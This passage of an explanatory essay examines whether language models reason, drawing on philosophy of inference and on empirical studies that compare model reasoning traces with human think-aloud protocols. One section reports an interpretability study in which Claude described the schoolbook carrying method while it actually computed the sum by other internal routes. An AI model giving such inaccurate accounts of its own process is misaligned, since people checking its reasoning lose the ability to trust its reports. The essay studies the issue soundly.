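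The conclusion follows because, if the models thought, they would be both rational and not rational. Stoljar and Zhang define a rational thinker as one whose inferences are mostly correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs that serve as its premises entail or confirm its conclusion.

To support premise 1, they imagine a being that never responds correctly to its evidence. They think we should conclude that it isn't a thinker, rather than an extraordinarily bad one. The premise allows for ordinary human lapses.

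Premise 2 assumes that a model's evidence would only concern words. If "60" usually follows "20 + 40 =" in the training text, that is evidence about what people write, and it doesn't support a conclusion about how fast two taps fill a tank. If the model's conclusions were about words too, its inferences might be correct, but only as inferences about words. Goldstein and Levinstein dispute this assumption in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, where they find quite strong evidence that language models represent the world. A model that represents taps and flows could have premises about them, provided these representations count as beliefs, which Goldstein and Levinstein leave open.

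Gottlieb and colleagues argue against premise 1 instead. They argue that an irrational being thinks, because it makes incorrect inferences, an incorrect inference is still an inference, and inferring is a kind of thinking. For example, a teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's homework doesn't conclude that the pupil inferred nothing.

They argue that all three theories support them. People can take premises to support a conclusion when they don't. A mind could have a bad rule built in, such as one leading from "Q" and "if P then Q" to "P". And if a storm left the sand in the riverbed slightly too thin to trap a giraffe, the lioness would still judge the giraffe safe to attack and would get kicked in the head.

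These cases show that a thinker can make some bad inferences, which is compatible with Premise 1, that a thinker can't make mostly bad ones. Chess players sometimes make illegal moves, but someone who made hardly any legal ones would not be playing chess, and Stoljar and Zhang could say the same about inference. Whether they would be right depends partly on the theory of inference. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a mind with only bad rules would still make inferences, because its conditions for inference don't require the rules to be good.

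### Whether models only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues think that if models think at all, they probably only associate, which is neither rational nor irrational. Gottlieb and colleagues therefore don't claim that models reason badly.

In an association, one thought activates another through a stored link, as Paris might make someone think of France. Reasons don't affect these links. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel sick at its smell even after learning that the fish had been poisoned. Associations can change through extinction or counterconditioning. In extinction, one thing keeps appearing without the other, so a dog that salivates at a bell stops after hearing it many times without getting food. Counterconditioning gives something the opposite value, as when a shock collar makes leaving the yard unpleasant for a dog. Inferences respond to evidence,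 so a person who discovered that bananas are red would stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana.

Gottlieb and colleagues use this contrast as a test. A transition between thoughts is probably associative if extinction and counterconditioning can directly change it and reasons can't. They apply the test to four ways of changing what a model writes.

| Method | Example | How they classify it |
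|---|---|---|
| More pre-training | A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" then trains on Wikipedia and stops writing "furiously" after "sleep" | Extinction |
| Training on human ratings | Low ratings stop a model from replying "that's a stupid question" | Counterconditioning |
| Changing a setting | A higher "temperature" makes the model choose unlikely words more often | Indirect, like putting electrodes in a brain |
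| Conversation | A user tells the model that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not a change by reasons |

Their treatment of training is fairly convincing. Even when graders reward a proof for its rigour, as in DeepSeek's work, training updates the model using the score, not the grader's reasons for it.

After seeing in a conversation that 1 gives 3, 2 gives 5 and 3 gives 7, a model can work out that 4 gives 9. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that this doesn't look much like association, but they object that a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed during a conversation. They think that any beliefs a model has are stored in its weights, so a user's message can't give it a new one. And unless the model believes what is in the message, the message can't supply the model's motivating reason.

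They also consider whether a message could work rationally by directing the model's attention. They reply that attention can be rationally criticized only when an inference guides it, so this explanation would require us to know already that the model infers.

The argument about weights is less convincing than the one about training. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgments as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs, and a passing judgment need not change any weights. The text of a conversation feeds into every later run through the network. If a user says that tap A is really a drain, a capable model will answer 6 hours instead of 2, much as the person in the banana example stops expecting yellow. The effect disappears with the conversation, so a defender could reply that the model has accepted a supposition and not revised a belief. But people infer from suppositions too, and Boghossian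 counts that as inference.

Buckner's theory raises another difficulty, because if inference is a refined form of association, a model that only associates could still infer. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that the boundary may not be sharp, but think their test still works as long as every direct way of changing a model is a form of extinction or counterconditioning. The test therefore depends again on how they treat conversation.

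### Reasoning in a weaker sense

Some researchers use "reasoning" to mean only what a system can do. Rothschild (2025) argues in *Language and Thought* that language models are the only AI systems that reason well across many areas, such as physics, number and other people's goals. He attributes this to how compactly language picks out what matters. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 192 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million.

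Rothschild uses "reasoning" to mean drawing reasonable conclusions "in the mechanical sense of spitting them out". He thinks people are using the word in another sense when they argue that models don't reason because they lack the right mental states. His standard still excludes some systems, such as one he imagines that writes fluent English but, when asked why American states have different birds as mascots, answers that birds build nests in many states.

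Gottlieb and colleagues would deny that this ability shows that the model itself makes inferences. Human vision has to work out distances from ambiguous images, but a subsystem does this, so a person who sees a tree hasn't inferred that it is there.

Others accept that models produce good conclusions but think "reasoning" is the wrong word for it. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, describes a model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next token. Logic would appear in such a system only as a regularity in its probabilities. He proposes measuring how much these change when someone rewords a question without altering its logic, and how far the model falls short of certainty about conclusions that follow by a rule:

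P(conclusion | premises) ≥ 1 − δ

If a model gave every conclusion that follows by modus ponens a probability of at least 0.97, δ (delta) would be 0.03 for that rule. Training rewards matching existing text, which doesn't guarantee a small δ. Højer therefore prefers to say that models perform "inference" in the statistician's sense of generalising from data.

These measures could be useful, but describing a model as a Markov kernel doesn't settle whether it reasons. A program that applied modus ponens perfectly would also be a Markov kernel, with a δ of 0. The philosophers' theories concern how a system arrives at its probabilities, which the kernel doesn't describe.

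Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, explain why the output looks like reasoning even if it isn't. People often write down abductive inferences, which go from an observation to a likely explanation, such as from a wet lawn to overnight rain. Models trained on such writing reproduce its form. In one of their examples, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model mentions a weak battery and thick oil, then picks the battery "based on your description", although nothing the user described favoured the battery over the oil. The phrase signals a basis for the conclusion, much as a reflection marker signals reconsideration.

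Floridi and colleagues attribute much of models' success on difficult tests to similar examples in the training data, and expect failures on truly new problems. That explanation has become harder to defend as models have helped mathematicians prove new theorems. But these successes don't show that a model infers in Boghossian's sense, because he would exclude a machine no matter what it proved.

### Assessing the argument and crediting the reasoner

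An evaluator can judge the arguments in a trace without taking a side in these disputes. The rates in Trace 2 contradict the question no matter whether a person, a model or a random process wrote them, and a reader can check the steps as they would check an anonymous proof. Evaluators can also test how revisable a model's answers are without a theory of what it means to respond to a reason.

Crediting the model with working out the combined rate from the two separate rates also requires that it based the combined rate on them. Experiments that alter or remove steps can show that an answer depends on the text, but dependence is not enough for inference. The depressive's gloomy thought depended on his cheerful one, yet he did not infer it from the cheerful thought. Blaming the model requires even more, because on Boghossian's account it would need control over its reasoning and the ability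 to have done otherwise.

If a model gave a hospital a wrong dose, the hospital could establish that a step in the reasoning was false and that the dose depended on it without deciding whether the model had reasoned carelessly. It would still have to decide who should be held responsible for the mistake. Boghossian's possible answers are the people who designed, built or used the machine.

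## How machine computation differs from human deliberation

Many reasoning traces read like a person thinking aloud, and most standards for judging them come from accounts of how people think. But people and models work under different limits, so the same written step can serve a different purpose in a model's reasoning than in a person's.

### Memory, effort and repeated attempts

People can hold only a few items in mind at once. Someone solving the tap problem without paper has to remember that tap A gives 20 litres an hour while working out the rate for tap B, and may forget the first figure. A model doesn't have this problem because its whole trace stays available to it. Writing helps it instead because one run through its network can do only a limited amount of computation. The space for writing is large but limited. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) points out that the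 prompt, the reasoning steps and the final output all count toward the same limit.

A person can also pause before the next word, but a model spends roughly the same computation on "the" as on "60", so it puts more effort into a problem mainly by writing more. Some recent models determine how much they write. In an example from the same guide, ChatGPT-5 spent less than 5 seconds reasoning and wrongly counted 77 references. In a new conversation, it spent about 400 seconds and counted correctly.

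The new conversation also let the model start from the question alone, whereas a person who retries a problem remembers the first attempt. A user can restart a model this way as often as they like. OpenAI ran o1 64 times per problem when it took the consensus of the model's answers. A trace is therefore one sample of what the model might have written, and another sample might use a different method or contain a different mistake.

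People and models also learn differently. A pupil usually learns division from a teacher who explains the method and corrects the pupil's working, while a reasoning model learns first by predicting text and then by being rewarded for right answers. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), which labels 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning, therefore uses human thought processes only as "descriptive templates" and does not claim that models share the mechanisms behind them.

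### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a model's explanation did not match its computation. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and told it to answer in one word, which left no room for written steps. They traced the internal activity that led to "95" and found two parallel routes that together produced the answer. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

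When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do sums internally without such help.

The researchers also tested whether the model used the last-digit table to produce its answers. The same component, for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, was active when the model completed the year in a journal citation, which it could find by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. When the researchers replaced that component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998 instead of 1995.

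Claude's explanation is a good argument for 95, and an evaluator who checked its groundedness and validity would find nothing wrong. Its only flaw is that it misdescribes what the model did. Unlike a trace, it also came after the answer. If Claude had written out the carrying first, those digits would have fed into the later runs and might well have produced the answer.

Other models add in other unfamiliar ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* finds that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposes that they add by rotating around it, like a hand moving around a clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, which uses circular representations of numbers for many kinds of addition, such as finding the month six months after August.

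An unfamiliar method can fail where people don't expect it to, though using one is not a fault in itself. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), the pretrained models it examined add from left to right and look only one digit ahead for a carry. In 147 + 255, the first digits make 3 and the next pair, 4 and 5, makes 9, so a model using this method would miss the carry and begin its answer with 3. But 7 and 5 make 12, which raises the middle column to 10 and the first digit to 4. The method works reasonably well for two numbers, since carries seldom pass through several columns, but much worse for longer lists of numbers. Someone who believed a model's claim that it carried digits from the right would not expect this weakness.

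Tracing a model's internal activity is not yet a practical way to check long chains of reasoning. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that people need a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### What people can report about their own thinking

People also give false accounts of how they reached a decision. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it.

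Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked to explain a choice give a plausible cause, often the one an outsider would guess, rather than observing the actual cause. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is similar, since most people would expect someone to add that way. Barez and colleagues suggest that people and models both describe many parallel processes as a single sequence of steps.

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended a narrower use of what people say, arguing that people can report the information they are attending to while they work. This is the basis of the think-aloud protocol, a record of what a person says while solving a problem. Researchers ask people to say their thoughts as they occur but not to explain them, because people who are asked for reasons may construct them. The shoppers' mistakes don't count against this method, because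 the shoppers were asked about causes after the event and had probably never attended to the position of the stockings.

Even a good protocol leaves things out. Someone who has solved many tap problems might say only "twenty, forty, so two hours", because people don't put well-practised steps into words. Psychologists therefore treat a protocol as evidence about thinking and, where they can, check it against an independent record such as eye movements. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) combines think-aloud protocols with behavioural data to build computational models of human decisions, and compares them with models built from behaviour alone.

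A model's raw trace is the part of its output most like a think-aloud protocol, the record of a person's spoken thoughts while solving a problem. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorted steps by the kind of thinking they express. Evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in raw traces but only 5.4% in the final solutions, where recalling facts and applying procedures made up nearly three-quarters. Anyone who compares a model's final solution with a person's spoken thoughts will find less reflection in the solution, partly because the two are different kinds of text. When developers hide the raw trace, users have little besides the final solution to compare.

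Models also write more smoothly than learners speak, even when asked to sound like them. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems, and asked GPT-4.1 to play a novice and supply the next remark. Its remarks were longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what had come before. After a student said "Two atoms", the model began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and reconstructed the whole solution. It also greatly overestimated how well the students would do. On average it predicted that they would get 69% of steps right, or 83% when it saw more of their work, but they got about 36% right.

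Borchers and colleagues attribute the smoothness partly to training on expert solutions, which leave out hesitation and false starts, and partly to the absence of the memory limits that break up human speech. GPT-4.1 was playing a role in the experiment rather than solving the problems for itself, but the result is still a reason not to treat a fluent trace as evidence that the reasoning behind it went well.

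### People and models on the same 30 problems

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares think-aloud protocols with models' traces on a large scale. The newest version defines 28 elements of reasoning. Four are properties that valid reasoning should keep, such as logical consistency. Five are metacognitive controls, such as judging one's own knowledge, and seven are ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause or by time. The other twelve are operations, such as verifying a step or working forward from known facts. GPT-4.1 marked each element in each trace as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2).

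The main collection has about 192,000 traces from 18 models, covering text, audio and images. To compare models with people directly, Li and colleagues wrote 30 problems that need no special expertise. Ten are story problems much like the tap problem, ten ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten are case analyses with no single right answer. They collected 1,346 recordings from 236 people who thought aloud, and 450 traces from 15 text models. News coverage such as The Decoder's gives different figures because it describes an earlier version, which had 171,485 model traces and only 54 human ones.

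Longer traces tend to contain more elements, so the researchers adjusted the scores for length:

adjusted score = score × log 368 ÷ log(number of words in the trace)

Scores are adjusted for length, with no change at the median of 368 words. In one problem, a friend who is warm in person takes a day or two to answer messages. A person talked about it for 285 words and the model Olmo-3-7B wrote 744, so a full score of 2 becomes 2.09 for the person and 1.79 for the model. Both responses concluded that the friends had different communication styles, but the person added that "timely texting is important to me", while the model's analysis took an outsider's view.

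The example fits the overall pattern. After the adjustment, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces. People more often considered their circumstances and their own knowledge and abilities.

#### How failed reasoning looks

Logical consistency distinguished successful traces from failed ones much better in people than in models. People's successful traces averaged 1.81 for consistency and their failed ones 1.02, while the models' successful traces averaged 1.94 and their failed ones only about 0.18 less. A reader can therefore often notice when a person's reasoning becomes inconsistent, but a model's failed trace usually still seems consistent.

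People who failed also expressed more self-doubt, such as saying they weren't good at this type of problem. Metacognitive controls made up 25% of their failed traces and 17% of their successful ones. Models showed no such increase. When models failed, they devoted 71% less of their reasoning to verifying steps and 44% less to evaluating overall progress than when they succeeded. Missing checks in a model's trace are a better warning of failure than contradictions.

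The size of the contrast depends on what counted as failure. GPT-4.1 passed an answer if it rated it at least as good as a reference answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference for problems that had no checkable answer. By this test, 836 of the human attempts failed and 507 succeeded, while the published averages imply that only about a fifth of the models' traces failed. A rambling spoken answer might have failed against a polished written reference because of its form. GPT-4.1 also marked consistency, so the same muddled transcript could have both failed and received a low consistency mark.

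#### Checking when there is no answer to check

The table gives the change in adjusted scores between the story problems and the case analyses.

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying individual steps | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Evaluating overall progress | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Setting and adjusting goals | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Assessing one's own knowledge | +0.12 | −0.16 |

Models checked much less when a problem had no fixed procedure, while people checked nearly as much as before. Models still scored higher than people for verification across all 30 problems (0.67 to 0.41), so the finding is about where models check. Li and colleagues link the drop to training on answers that a program can verify. A model trained this way, such as R1-Zero, can't earn a reward for asking whether a plan is fair to everyone affected.

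#### Solving before understanding the problem

Models often start building a solution before they have worked out what matters in the problem. In the large collection, working forward from known facts came first in 36% of traces on routine calculations and 45% of those on diagnosis problems, more often than any other element. Li and colleagues built a typical sequence of seven elements by following the most common transitions, and another by following the transitions most closely associated with success. The second sequence began with picking out the relevant details. People most often began that way on diagnosis problems and case analyses.

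In the tap problem, this could determine whether a model notices that tap A has become a drain before it starts adding rates. But working forward immediately is often fine. On story problems, the successful sequences of both people and models began that way. The contrast was also weaker on the shared case analyses, where the models' typical sequence also picked out relevant details early. Each sequence is a composite, so perhaps few traces follow it from start to finish.

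#### Telling models how to proceed

Li and colleagues then tested whether models would do better if told which order to follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the successful sequence for each type of problem into written instructions. For a dilemma, the instructions were to isolate the conflicting values, then generate possible resolutions, then check the decisive details for consistency. Each of 15 models tried 50 problems of each type, half of which it had originally answered correctly.

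The five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems overall and 18.8 on dilemmas. Across all problem types, their accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.3%. The middle five barely changed, and the weakest five lost 3.6 points on average, with DeepScaleR-1.5B losing 13.1. Li and colleagues conclude that capable models have abilities they don't use unprompted, and that weaker ones can't follow an elaborate plan and solve the problem at the same time.

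Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference answers for problems that can't be checked, so some of the gains may have come from models producing answers more like its own. The largest gain was on dilemmas, where this matters most. The experiment also compared the instructions with no instructions. Comparing them with a prompt of the same length that listed the same elements in a random order would show whether the order helped.

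The rest of the comparison has limits too. A language model did the labelling. Two people labelled a pilot set to help develop its instructions, but the agreement figure in the paper, 0.593, is for a separate survey of research papers. People leave out practised steps when they speak, so they may have verified more than they said aloud. The 15 models have open weights and between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, which puts them well behind the best models of late 2026. Those newer models may check their work on open-ended problems either more consistently or less.

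### Shared mistakes and different rules

Newer experiments complicate the idea that people reason from principles while models match patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, the better answer is that it gets colder, but both people and models often missed this. People were right 71% of the time overall. When the researchers asked a second group again about questions they had answered wrongly, people tended to repeat their mistakes and even justified them.

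The types of question that people found harder were generally also harder for Gemma-4-12B, a small open model (correlation 0.89). DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than people, at 90% and 87%, but their responses were less like people's. The researchers then disturbed individual units inside models and found that units responding to the particular content of a scenario did more to make the models' answers resemble people's than units responding to its abstract structure. This is direct evidence about the models but only suggestive about people, since two systems can make the same mistakes through different mechanisms.

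Models and people sometimes differ because they apply different rules. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. In one item, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. In strict logic, Paul might still have got the money for another reason, but people usually take Mary to mean that he gets it only if he mows. Some models kept to the strict reading throughout.

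Ozeki, Ando and colleagues found in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) that training for reasoning can strengthen this tendency. One of their test inferences goes from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" to "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". Classical logic allows it because it counts an "if" statement as true whenever the first part is false. Hardly anyone would accept this inference in conversation, but the four reasoning models almost always accepted it, and telling them to use everyday common sense only partly changed their judgments. Specialists in logic decided which inferences were acceptable in everyday life, so the results show a departure from the specialists' judgment, not from measured human responses.

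A step can therefore be valid in formal logic and still misread what someone meant. Evaluators need to decide which rules apply before they mark the step. The strict reading is appropriate for a proof, and the ordinary one for an assistant helping Paul claim his €50.

### Whether machines should meet human standards

One reason to hold machines to human standards of deliberation is that people have to live with the results. A patient who disputes a dose needs reasons that a person can examine, however the machine computed it. Human habits of good thinking may also suit the problems themselves, whoever is solving them. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the elements most closely linked to success were largely the same for people and models, and their successful sequences shared five of seven elements. If two such different reasoners succeed in similar ways, the most likely explanation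 is that the problems require it. The shared mistakes with soup and stoves also support using human standards, because a remedy for a human error might work on a machine that makes the same error.

Opponents can reply that a method should be judged by its results. They can say that Claude's two routes to 95 are no worse than carrying, and that forcing a model to add as pupils do would gain nothing. DeepSeek withheld human examples of reasoning from R1-Zero on similar grounds. Opponents can also object to a double standard, since the shoppers could not say why they chose their stockings, yet nobody concludes that people should never be trusted to choose.

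The charge has some merit against anyone who demands that a machine fully explain its own workings, but less against closer scrutiny of machines in general. We know from long experience which human abilities go together. A pupil who can add two long numbers can nearly always add three, but a model that looks only one digit ahead may not be able to. When we can't assume that success on one problem carries over to the next, we need more evidence about the method or more testing.

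Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate two kinds of standard. Some, such as groundedness, validity and openness to a good objection, apply to any argument, regardless of how it was produced. The rates in Trace 2, for example, are ungrounded whether a pupil or a network wrote them. Other standards are practices that people adopted to make up for their own weaknesses, and each needs a separate justification before we apply it to a machine.

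| Practice | Why it helps people | Does it help a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing down intermediate results | Working memory is small | Yes, but because one run through the network can do only so much |
| Delaying judgment on a first idea | The easiest idea is tempting | Sometimes, since models also defend early answers |
| Rereading the work | People forget steps and slip | Only if the second look can catch what the first one missed |
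| Asking someone else to check | People favour their own arguments | Often, if the critic doesn't share the model's errors |
| Showing the standard method | It suggests that a pupil can solve similar problems | Only if the model's answer depends on that method |

The practices in the table are worth requiring where experiments show that they make a model more accurate or easier to correct. The guidance experiment is a first test of this, and its results differ between strong and weak models. Requiring expressions of self-doubt without such a test would be risky. People expressed self-doubt more often in failed attempts, so it may help a listener spot trouble, but a model trained to express it might do so just as often when its reasoning is sound.

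Machines also have weaknesses that human standards were never designed to catch. A confused pupil usually sounds confused, but a model may produce a fluent, consistent trace even when its attempt has failed. A teacher has no need to ask a pupil the same question 16 times with no memory of the earlier attempts, but an evaluator has good reason to do this with a model, because its next answer may contradict the last.
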